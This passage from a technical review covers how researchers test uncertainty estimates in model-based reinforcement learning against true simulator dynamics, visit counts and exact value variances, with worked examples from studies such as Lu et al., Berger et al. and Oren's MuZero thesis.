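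Negative log-likelihood penalizes a model for giving low probability to what happened. For a normal distribution with stated deviation σ and error e, it is

½ ln(2πσ²) + e²/(2σ²)

The first term grows when the stated deviation is too large, and the second when it is too small. The score combines order, scale and prediction accuracy in one number, so a bad score could come from any of the three. The table gives the four scores for the example, for the same estimates multiplied by three, and for an estimator that always outputs 0.995, the root mean square of the five errors.

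| Stated deviations | Rank correlation | Root mean square standardized error | Errors within two deviations | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 4.07 |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.17 |
| 0.995 everywhere | undefined | 1 | 100% | 1.41 |

The constant estimator contains no information about where the agent is likely to be wrong, but it beats the original estimates on every score except rank correlation. A researcher therefore needs at least one score for how well the estimates rank the errors and one for how well they match the size of the errors.

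The perfect rank correlation in the example is also unrealistic. Suppose the five stated deviations are exactly right and the errors are normally distributed with those deviations. Over many states, the rank correlation between stated deviation and error size would be only about 0.50, because a prediction with a large deviation is often close to the truth by chance. This upper limit is higher when the true deviations vary more from state to state, so a correlation of 0.6 may be excellent in one test and mediocre in another.

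### Which states to test

Test states can come from at least four sources. The agent's training data are the easiest to get, but the model has already fitted them, so errors there may be unusually small. New transitions from the agent's current policy measure errors in the states the agent now visits, but not in those it avoids. Uniform sampling covers both, and is the obvious choice on a grid of 16 squares. For a robot, however, most random combinations of joint angles and speeds never occur, so a uniform test would mostly measure irrelevant errors. The fourth source is the states that the learned model generates during planning. Planning exploits the model's mistakes, so errors in these states can do the most damage.

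In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Several offline methods train a policy inside a learned model and subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward, to keep the policy away from the model's mistakes. In theory, the penalty should measure the distance between the learned and true dynamics. The agent can't compute that distance, so each method uses a different substitute. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of substitute matters.

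Lu and colleagues compared six penalties on HalfCheetah and Hopper, a two-legged and a one-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All six use the same ensemble of networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a variance. In the first test, they trained the ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on datasets that other policies had collected in the same environment.

For the second test, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty. They kept the five policies whose rewards the model overestimated most and ran them in the model to generate sequences of states. Then they loaded every imagined state and action into MuJoCo and compared the next state it produced with the model's prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between five of the penalties and the true squared error. The sixth, the ensemble's variance, scored almost the same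 as its standard deviation.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, imagined states | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks' averages | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance that any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
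| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the best penalties ranked errors much less well in the imagined states, which matter for planning, than in recorded data, with the correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.61. On Hopper they did about equally well in both tests. Part of the drop on HalfCheetah could come from a narrower range of errors among the imagined states, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect estimator. Still, testing only on recorded data would have overstated how well the penalties rank errors in planning.

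A simulator may be unable to represent the states that a learned model imagines. A neural network may predict that an agent is on row 2.4 of a grid or that a robot's foot is inside the floor. MuJoCo accepted almost any combination of state and action, but Lu and colleagues had to clip extreme values to between −10 and 10. MuJoCo also required a displacement value that the learned model didn't predict, which the researchers set to zero after finding that it didn't affect the dynamics.

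Clipping or rounding changes the state, so the researcher should query the learned model again at the changed state. Otherwise the learned model and the true model predict from different states. If no sensible nearby state exists, the researcher can exclude the case and report how many were excluded. Excluding cases without reporting them may make the estimator look better than it is, since these are often the cases where the learned model is most wrong.

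Lu and colleagues also measured how far each imagined state and action lay from the nearest example in the training data. They tested how well the penalties picked out the 10% of steps with the largest errors, and separately the 10% furthest from the data. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher for a large-error step than for an ordinary step 90% of the time, and higher for a step far from the data 79% of the time. In one Hopper sequence, the model made a large error close to its training data, and elsewhere predicted accurately far from it.

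Distance from the data is a poor substitute for true error when testing these penalties, because it would count justified confidence about an unfamiliar state as a mistake.

### When the order is enough

If an agent uses uncertainty to choose the most uncertain of several places, or to discard the least reliable tenth of its predictions, its uncertainty estimates only need to be in the right order. If it adds the uncertainty to a value, their relative sizes matter too. Suppose one action has value 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and another has value 0.75 and standard deviation 0.5. With a weight of 1, adding the standard deviations gives 1.2 and 1.25, so the agent tries the second action. Adding the variances gives 1.04 and 1.0, so it tries the first. Variances and standard deviations always have the same order, but no single weight makes them equivalent in every state.

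When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings, penalties based on the ensemble's variance never achieved high performance on Hopper, while those based on its standard deviation did. On HalfCheetah, variance-based penalties gave large improvements.

Exploration also requires the uncertainty to shrink at a suitable rate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can keep an agent exploring places it already understands well. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure caused by rescaling the bonus within each batch of experience. As episodes become more alike, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the agent still receives a clear ranking of episodes while it explores less and less of the environment.

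Confidence sets, like safety constraints, need uncertainty estimates with the correct scale. The method in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) considers every model within a certain number of stated deviations of the average prediction, and its guarantees hold only if this set contains the true dynamics. In the five-state example, a set with a radius of two stated deviations would exclude the true dynamics in every state.

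### Correcting the scale

Malik and colleagues proposed a correction that an agent can learn without an oracle. The agent holds out some of its transitions, trains its model on the rest, and checks how often the held-out outcomes fall below each quantile the model predicts. If only 60% of them fall below the model's 90% quantile, a small additional model learns to relabel that point as the 60% quantile. The agent repeats the procedure as it collects more data. Fitting the correction to the oracle's outputs instead would give the agent information from the oracle.

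One test of the correction used a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. On artificial data that met the assumptions of the agent's linear model, the correction made no difference, because the model was already calibrated. On real data, where the assumptions failed, it raised the total reward from 558 to 678 in one task and from 208 to 604 in another, out of a possible 1,200.

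Malik and colleagues also applied the correction to ordering perishable goods, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Unmet demand fell from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped, though waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. The combined loss fell from about 20,500 units to 16,800. On HalfCheetah, the corrected agent needed half as much experience as the previous leading method to reach the best performance then known.

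The correction uses the same curve in every state, so for normally distributed predictions it multiplies all the stated deviations of a given quantity by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. It could fix the five-state example completely, but it would do nothing for the constant estimator, which already has the right overall scale. It also relies on transitions from places the agent has visited. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) lets the correction vary with the surroundings and guarantees a chosen failure rate, but only if new transitions resemble those used for calibration. For example, the method can widen its intervals for icy roads only after the vehicle has driven on some ice.

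Later comparisons have found ensembles overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) compared ensembles with single networks on Hopper. Their preferred network is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, using the earlier parts to predict the later ones. It can therefore learn, for example, that the sine and cosine of a joint angle must be consistent.

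Benechehab and colleagues scored calibration by the largest gap between predicted and observed cumulative frequencies, where 0 is perfect. On data from a moderately skilled policy, the gap was 0.056 for the autoregressive network and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble's distributions were too wide. The researchers suggest that each network's variance already matched its errors, and that disagreement between the networks widened the combined distribution.

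Policies trained with the autoregressive model scored an average of 67 on this dataset, compared with 14 for the ensemble, on a scale where 100 is a fully trained agent. This is only limited evidence that calibration caused the improvement, because the experiment covered one environment with three training runs per model, and the two models produced almost equal scores on data from a random policy.

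Singh found the opposite error in the uncertainty-aware version of the Robotic World Model, which estimates uncertainty only from the disagreement among five networks. In one-step predictions on 20 recorded trajectories, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.83. But the average error was 8.3 times the average disagreement, and for normally distributed errors it should be about 0.8 times. Only 16% of errors lay within one predicted standard deviation. One reason is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they make many of the same mistakes. In a small test with Singh's own models, the disagreement among fully separate networks was closer to the right size but still too small.

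Each network also predicts its own variance, which the method discards, and this variance had collapsed to almost nothing. During training, the code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the real outcome y. On average, for a prediction with mean μ and deviation σ, this penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The network can always lower it by reducing σ, even where the real outcomes are random. A researcher who trusted the method's description would have taken the tiny variance as evidence that little in the robot's world is random.

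Multiplying the disagreement by a suitable factor brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but errors beyond two standard deviations remained more common than in a normal distribution. Singh worked with recorded data and couldn't query the robot's true dynamics, so the test doesn't cover states that the robot never reached. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which examines the same model, adds that a one-step check understates how much the disagreement underestimates the error in longer predictions.

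### Learned novelty and true visit counts

For estimators that measure only how familiar a state is, the natural comparison is with the exact visit counts that a simulator makes available.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a pseudo-count from a density model, which learns how probable each screen of a game is. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from another occurrence of it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

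N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, because 0.02 is 2/100 and 0.0297 is about 3/101. A screen similar to familiar ones can have a positive pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen it.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero on the first arrival, grew roughly in line with the real count, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them did not match the ratio between the real counts. The researchers showed that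 the long-run ratio of pseudo-count to real count depends on how fast the density model learns about each state. An exploration bonus based on the pseudo-counts still helped in practice. With a suitable weight on the bonus, their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used no density model. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips 20 coins, records heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the image. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction for each coin is the average of its flips for that state. After n visits,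 the square of each coin's average has an expected value of 1/n, so the root mean square of the network's 20 outputs approximates the bonus 1/√n.

"Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning" compared three exploration bonuses with true visit counts on a grid of 42 by 42 squares, which the agent saw only as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the true values of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a square. PixelCNN got the scale wrong and gave the same bonus to squares the agent had visited once and squares it had visited 25 times. The error of RND's trained network followed the general trend but with much more scatter, and it fell faster than 1/√n on frequently visited squares. RND was not designed to produce 1/√n, so its scatter is a more serious fault than its scale.

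An agent that follows its bonus determines which states it sees, so the three methods had been tested on different data. Lobel and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment, a taxi game in which a random policy chose every move and only the bonus networks learned. The coin-flip method was again the most accurate, both in a small version with about 900 visited states and in a larger one with about 6,500.

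These comparisons cover only states that the agent had visited at least once. The coin-flip network alone tends to give unfamiliar images a bonus near zero, but an exploring agent needs a high one. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a bonus of about 1. To test whether this works in unvisited parts of the grid, a researcher has to place the agent there in the simulator and record the bonus.

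Two later variants of RND are also designed to recover counts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) proves that its network yields an unbiased estimate of 1/n if training finds the best possible fit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) splits its bonus into a term proportional to 1/n and a term for the gap between the network and that best fit. Comparing the bonus with true counts can show how much the gap matters in a real run.

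Accurate counts didn't always improve exploration. On the 42-by-42 grid, where moves had no random element, the coin-flip agent performed about as well as the one using RND. Its advantage grew when Lobel and colleagues replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. The bonus 1/√n suits environments with randomness, where an agent needs many attempts to estimate a probability. When an action always has the same result, the agent can learn everything about that step from one attempt, but after 25 visits a bonus of 1/√25, or 0.2, still rewards it for going back.

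## Scoring uncertainty over long predictions and in value estimates

When an agent plans, its model makes many predictions in a row, each starting from the last predicted state. A one-step score measures the error of a single prediction from a given state, so it doesn't measure how errors build up along a rollout or whether the predicted states stay close to the real ones.

The same one-step error can lead to different errors over a long prediction, depending on the system's dynamics. Suppose a model overestimates the distance a robot moves by 1 cm per step. If earlier errors persist unchanged, the predicted position is off by 50 cm after 50 steps. If the dynamics enlarge existing errors by 10% per step, as can happen in an unstable system, the error reaches 11.6 m. If they shrink existing errors by 10% per step, the error levels off at about 10 cm.

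A rollout can also reach a familiar state that the real agent would not be in. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall into a corridor where it has already collected plenty of data. Every later prediction may be correct for that corridor, and an ensemble will agree on it because of that data, but the real agent is still on the other side of the wall. A one-step test that puts the simulator into each imagined state would find one large error at the wall and none afterwards, although every later state in the rollout is wrong.

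### Replaying the predicted actions

To measure the error of a whole rollout, a researcher starts the learned model and the simulator in the same state. The agent chooses its actions inside the model, and the simulator then executes the same actions in order without resets. The distance between the two states at each step is the accumulated error.

The simulator must replay the recorded actions. A policy that reacted to the simulator's states would soon choose different actions, and the distance would then reflect both the model's error and the policy's response to it. In a stochastic environment, the test must be repeated many times, as in the one-step case.

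Researchers should compare the uncertainty estimate with the error separately at each number of steps. Error usually grows along a rollout, so if they pooled all the steps, even an estimator that only counted steps would correlate with error. At step 30, for example, they should check whether the rollouts with the highest uncertainty also have the largest errors.

### Stopping a rollout in time

Many agents train their policy on rollouts from a learned model, and accumulated error then distorts what the policy learns. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, derived a limit on the damage. Let Δ be the largest difference, within some region of states, between the probabilities that the learned and the true model give to the same event. Let r be the largest possible reward. For rollouts that stay in the region from step 0 to step T,

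real return ≥ predicted return − 2r · Σ γᵗ (t + 1) Δ

where the sum runs over t from 0 to T. The factor t + 1 comes from compounding, because the state at step t contains the errors of all the steps before it. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.41 for a rollout of six steps, or 7% of the highest possible return. For 50 steps it is 18.5, or 47%.

Short rollouts keep this term small but make the agent shortsighted. The alternative is to keep Δ small by using the model only where it is accurate. An earlier method lengthened all rollouts on a fixed schedule during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead stop each rollout as soon as the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, so rollouts through well-known regions can run longer.

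A pendulum with known dynamics illustrates the idea. The training data traced a spiral through its two-dimensional state space. Maps of the model's true error and the ensemble's disagreement looked similar, with low values near the spiral and high values away from it. The agent needs only the disagreement to decide when to stop its rollouts.

The proof has a gap that matters later. In the proof, the rollout stops when either the imagined or the real sequence of states leaves the accurate region. A learning agent can't observe the real sequence, so the practical method checks only the imagined one and assumes that the two stay close.

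A threshold on each step also misses small errors that add up. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy from 2025 called Infoprop. It treats the predictions of the networks in an ensemble as noisy observations of the same true distribution and combines them into one prediction. It also estimates how much information about the environment each step loses, and stops the rollout when the loss in one step or in total becomes too large.

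On a one-dimensional random walk, ordinary sampling from the ensemble made the walk look much more random than it was, because it treated disagreement between the networks as randomness in the walk. Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real distribution. With Infoprop, a small unicycle robot also learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world experience and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The robot experiment is good evidence that the rollouts were useful for training, but nobody could check the uncertainty estimates themselves against the robot's true dynamics, which were unknown.

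### Rollouts that return to familiar states

These methods use models of physical state, such as joint angles and speeds. Agents that learn from camera images usually predict in a latent space instead, where a list of numbers summarizes what the agent has seen. Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, trains its policy almost entirely on imagined latent rollouts. Several researchers have added ensembles to Dreamer-type models, assuming that disagreement works there as it does for physical states.

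Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this assumption on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged body, running with a cheetah-like body, and hopping on one leg. They trained five agents per task, each for a million steps, and repeated the experiment with a version of the model that uses discrete latent variables. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Training these networks didn't change the model.

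For each trained agent, the researchers picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each start, they ran two kinds of 50-step rollout, ten times each. In the first, the model received a real image after every step, so it never predicted more than one step ahead. In the second, it received no further images, and the policy chose its actions from imagined states, as it does during Dreamer's training. The simulator then executed the same actions, and a decoder added for the measurement converted the latent states into body positions for comparison.

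With real images, the predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate. From unfamiliar starts, the error was high at first and fell as the images corrected the latent state. Without images, the error grew over the 50 steps from both kinds of start, but the uncertainty didn't. It stayed low and flat from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

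The predictions with real images were accurate, which they would not have been if the decoder were the main source of error. The researchers had selected the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, so almost any later state would have less. This weakens the fall in uncertainty from those starts as evidence. Selection can't explain why uncertainty stayed flat from the familiar starts while the error grew.

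Berger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to an attractor, a region that draws rollouts in. When a latent rollout leaves the states the model was trained on, the next predictions lead back toward them, even if the real body couldn't make that movement, as when the rollout passes through the wall in the earlier example. Once the rollout is back, the five networks' predictions agree, and each may be correct about the next latent step.

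A model of physical state behaved differently. The researchers took an ensemble from the Infoprop work, trained on a similar running task, and started it in an unfamiliar state. Its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. Such a rollout is useless for training, but a threshold on disagreement would stop it. In the latent model, a threshold could reject unfamiliar starts at the first step, but it would let rollouts from familiar starts continue. A limit on total uncertainty wouldn't help much either, because if every step adds about the same small amount, the limit only sets the length of the rollout.

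The imagined rollouts also predicted too much reward. The researchers compared predicted rewards with those the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 random starts per agent. The predictions were accurate when the model received real images but systematically too high when it didn't. A trained agent has mostly seen states from successful behavior, so a rollout that drifts back to familiar states tends to predict high rewards. If a running robot stumbles, for example, the model may predict that it will soon be running again.

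Another possible cause of the excess reward is that the policy, which learned to maximize predicted reward in this same model, found actions whose reward the model overestimates. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Running a policy that had not trained in the model would help, since it could not have learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

The measurements of error, uncertainty and reward are averages over hundreds or thousands of rollouts, but the evidence for the attractor is weaker. The researchers compressed the latent states to two dimensions, drew the average direction of movement at each point, and overlaid individual rollouts from the best agent for each task. The pictures were similar across all four tasks and both versions of the model, but Berger and colleagues call them observations rather than definitive findings. The contrast with the physical-state model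 also comes from example rollouts, on only one task. The researchers suspect that the attractor comes from how latent-state models learn to compress images, in which case a better uncertainty estimator alone would not fix the problem.

### Exact value uncertainty in small worlds

Many methods estimate value uncertainty by adding up local uncertainty over predicted future states. If the predictions drift back to familiar states, the sum will be too small even when every local estimate is correct. The summation method can also introduce its own errors, which researchers can isolate in environments small enough for exact calculation.

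An agent's uncertainty about a policy's value can be compared with two references. The first is the policy's true value, calculated from the true model. The second is the correct uncertainty, which is the exact posterior variance of the value. To calculate it, the researcher chooses a prior, updates it with the agent's data, draws many possible models from the posterior, solves the Bellman equation for each one, and takes the variance of the resulting values. This second calculation doesn't use the true model.

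Suppose an agent needs two successful steps to reach a prize of 100 and gets nothing if either step fails. Given the agent's data, the first step succeeds with probability 0.6 or 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4 or 0.5, and all four combinations are equally likely. Without discounting, the value at the start is 24, 28, 30 or 35, and the exact variance of these values is 15.7.

The uncertainty Bellman equation tries to get this variance without solving every possible model. When the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain, the recursion given earlier takes the form

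U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² E[U(s′)]

Here u is the local uncertainty, U is the value uncertainty, and E is the expectation under the agent's average model. At the second step, the value is 40 or 50, so its variance is 25. At the first step, the usual local uncertainty is the variance of the success probability (0.0025) times the square of the average value that follows (45), which is 5.06. The equation adds 0.65 × 25, because the agent reaches the second step with an average probability of 0.65. The total is 21.3, which is 36% too high.

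The excess comes from the factor 0.65. If the agent reaches the second step with probability p, an error in the second step's value changes the starting value only p times as much, so its variance should be multiplied by p². The average of p² is 0.425, and 5.06 + 0.425 × 25 gives the exact variance of 15.7. If the policy and every plausible model are deterministic, p is always 0 or 1, so p² equals p and the excess disappears.

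*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* was explicit that its recursion gives an upper bound, and Oren and colleagues also derive a bound. Luis Goncalves (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, shows how to remove the excess. The thesis contains an example with the same probabilities and the same totals, 21.3 and 15.7. Its corrected equation keeps the recursion but subtracts the excess from the local term:

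| At the first step | Upper bound | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Local uncertainty | 5.06 | −0.56 |
| Uncertainty carried back from the second step | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Value variance | 21.3 | 15.7 |

A negative local uncertainty only cancels the excess that the recursion adds. It can't be interpreted as a variance, so a researcher who inspects the local terms one by one might mistake it for a bug.

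The corrected equation is exact only if the agent's beliefs about each state-action pair are independent of its beliefs about the others, and no episode visits the same state twice. If the agent can slip and return to the same square, the unknown probability of slipping affects both the next step and the value of everything after it, and the equation does not account for this link. Most environments, including the 16-square grid, allow such returns.

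In a thesis, Luis Goncalves measured how much this matters for a related method that learns the whole distribution of possible values. In a two-parameter example, the method matched the exact distribution when no state could recur, and its error grew steadily as returning to a state became more likely. In a more realistic test, an agent moved through three connected rooms of 25 squares each. Goncalves compared the learned distribution after 1, 10 and 100 episodes with the exact one for the same data. Both narrowed around the true value as data accumulated. The learned distribution was accurate near its middle and least accurate at its extremes, which safety constraints depend on.

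### From exact variance to better decisions

A tighter estimate should also help an agent explore, since an inflated bonus leads it to places where it has little left to learn. Luis Goncalves tested this in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must take a penalty at every step to reach it. The grids had up to 40 rows, and each agent had 1,000 episodes.

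The corrected equation led to the lowest regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy. It did better than the upper bound, the plain variance of an ensemble, and an established method that follows one randomly drawn model per episode. DeepSea is deterministic, but the agent's prior allowed for randomness, so the bound was still too high. The comparison slightly favored the corrected equation, because Luis Goncalves allowed small negative local uncertainties in this environment after finding that they improved its results.

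In a second test, the agent started in the middle of seven connected rooms, with a small reward at its starting square and the largest reward in the rightmost room. The agent could return to earlier squares, so the corrected equation's conditions no longer held, but it again had the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes. Low regret is indirect evidence of the estimate's accuracy, since an inaccurate bonus can happen to suit a particular maze.

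In the thesis, Luis Goncalves had to give up the exact calculation for simulated robots. With neural networks, the local uncertainty that the theory requires was often around 0.001, too small to train on. He replaced it with the variance among several critics, networks that estimate value. This variance already includes uncertainty about the future, and the recursion adds that uncertainty again. If the critics' variance were the same everywhere and γ were 0.99, the recursion would produce 49 times that variance, or seven times the standard deviation. Such an estimate can still rank actions usefully, but its scale has no direct meaning.

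On 12 offline datasets from simulated robots, an agent that subtracted this inflated estimate scored 70.4 on average, compared with 55.8 for one that used the critics' variance directly. This advantage disappeared when both agents also took the lower of two value estimates as a further precaution, with scores of 70.2 and 72.7 respectively. A plausible reason, also given in the thesis, is that the combined penalty was too strong. Scores like these depend on the weight of the penalty, so they can't establish which estimate is closer to the correct uncertainty.

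### Single networks that imitate an ensemble

Training many critics is expensive, so some newer methods try to get the same information from one model. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, adapted RND to value uncertainty. One network again keeps its random initial weights. Let g(s, a) be its output. The researchers invent a reward for every recorded transition:

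g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

When these rewards are summed with discounting along a path, every term except the first cancels, so the correct value of (s, a) is g(s, a). A second network is trained to predict this value from the recorded transitions, using the actions a′ that the policy would choose. If the data cover everything the policy will do, the network can recover g. If the policy will later take an action that is missing from the data, the network has no reward to learn from at that point, and an error remains at all the earlier states. The error therefore reflects gaps in the data further along the agent's path, which ordinary RND does not detect.

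Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks. They then compared a practical version with an ensemble of 128 networks in a simple chain of states, using data that contained only one of two actions. Both methods gave high uncertainty at the start of the chain for policies likely to choose the missing action later, and low uncertainty near the end.

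In the main test, an agent in a grid world had to open a door of a given color, after learning from recordings of an expert that always failed at certain doors, such as those on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could reject some of the colors, and it then had to attempt one of the rest. An agent that estimates its value uncertainty well should reject the doors where its plan goes beyond the recorded data. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest grids.

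| How the agent rejected doors | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| The new method | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The new method matched the large ensemble with much less computation. Plain RND did worse than random rejection because nearly all the starting situations were familiar and the gaps in the data came later. An RND variant with an added mechanism for unfamiliar inputs did much better, scoring 10.41 and 5.64.

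Zanger's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes this work and aims to reproduce the uncertainty of a whole ensemble with a single efficient model. Another single-network method in the thesis is tested on detecting shifted data and on exploring a three-dimensional video game. Such methods are judged against an ensemble or by the quality of the decisions they lead to. An ensemble is a convenient reference, but Jiménez and colleagues found that its variance can be a small fraction of the variance over fresh datasets, so a model that imitated it perfectly could underestimate that variance just as badly.

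### Checking values with simulated returns

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared value estimates with average returns from the simulator, in worlds too large to calculate values exactly, to find out why value uncertainty often fails in deep networks. Its estimator makes several value predictions and adds a different fixed random function to each so that they stay different, as the improved ensemble in the Neural Testbed does.

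Temporal-difference learning trains a value estimate toward the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The random functions interfere with this because the difference between a function's outputs at the two states acts like an extra, meaningless reward in the target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues split the learning among three networks. One learns the value from real rewards only, another learns to cancel the random functions on familiar states, and the third carries the remaining disagreement back from later states.

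To compare the two designs, they froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks, so the correct values stayed fixed. For the pole on a cart, they chose six configurations, from balanced upright to hanging at the end of the rail, and combined each with 20 rotation speeds. From each of these 120 states, they ran the policy 16 times in the simulator for up to 2,500 steps. Long runs are necessary because at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size. The average of the 16 runs, used as the reference, still has some noise because its standard error is one quarter of the standard deviation between runs.

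The researchers set the state directly, so they could include states that the policy rarely or never reaches. They used 30,000 visited states to estimate how common each test state was, and labeled the most common third familiar and the least common third unfamiliar. For every smoothness of the random functions they tried, the divided design separated the two groups better, and its uncertainty correlated more strongly with the actual value error. Its estimate of the starting state's value also stayed closer to the simulated returns.

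The final exploration agent uses a modified version of the tested design. In the tested design, disagreements carried back from different future states can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. The exploration agent sums their absolute values instead, which gave a stronger and more stable bonus. It reached more new states than the competing methods, but its bonus is not the quantity the researchers compared with the simulated returns.

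## Giving MuZero true visit counts during planning

An agent with a good uncertainty estimator can still explore badly if another part of it fails. Besides scoring the estimator, a researcher can replace it with an oracle to test whether the rest of the agent works. Oren did this with MuZero in a 2022 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. During planning, the agent received exact visit counts for the real states that its planned moves would reach. Oren, Vadocz, Spaan and Böhmer later developed the thesis into the paper *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and was revised in May 2026.

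### Replacing one part to test the others

Oren gave MuZero an estimator that assigns uncertainty to predicted rewards and values, formulas that carry that uncertainty through the search tree, and a modified search rule that steers the agent toward uncertain branches. Training also had to change so that the agent could learn good behavior from exploratory moves. A failure in any of these parts could stop the method from working.

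Running the agent once with exact visit counts from an oracle and once with an ordinary estimator helps show whether the estimator is causing failures. If the agent fails even with exact counts, a better estimator is unlikely to help. If it succeeds with exact counts but fails with the ordinary estimator, the estimator is probably the cause. If it succeeds with both, the method can tolerate the ordinary estimator's errors, at least on that task.

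Oren used an ensemble as the ordinary estimator. The full method also covers uncertainty about which hidden state follows an action. Oren judged this the hardest kind to estimate and set it to zero in both agents, so the experiments don't test the formulas that carry it through the tree.

### Why MuZero's hidden states can't be counted

Counting visits to a state requires identifying that state each time the agent returns to it. MuZero plans with hidden states that change as its networks train, so the same environment state can have different hidden states at different points in training.

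Grouping similar hidden states under one count wouldn't solve the problem, because MuZero may give very different places the same hidden state. Oren and colleagues describe what can happen when only the goal gives a reward. Until the agent finds the goal, every move it has seen had a reward of zero and led to a state with a value of zero. MuZero could predict all of this perfectly with a single hidden state for the whole world. On the 16-square grid, a counter applied to that hidden state would record 500 visits after 500 moves, so the corner with the treasure would count as familiar even though the agent had never visited it.

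Other estimators that work on hidden states have the same weakness. RND would also assign the corner low uncertainty, because its input would be the same there as everywhere else. An ensemble of transition networks has the further problem that MuZero's training never specifies what the next hidden state should be. Each network could therefore learn its own representation, and differences between their outputs wouldn't indicate missing data.

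### Following the plan in the real environment

To count real states during planning, the agent runs the true model alongside its learned one:

1. At the start of a search, the true model is in the same state as the agent.
2. The search selects a sequence of actions. MuZero's networks predict the hidden states, rewards and values along the way, as usual.
3. The true model executes the same actions, so that each hidden state in the tree has a matching real state.
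4. A counter looks up how often the agent has visited that real state in its actual experience. Simulated visits don't change the count.
5. The agent converts the count n into a local uncertainty and stores it in the tree.

For the last step, Oren and colleagues use the formula

local uncertainty = 1/(n + ε)

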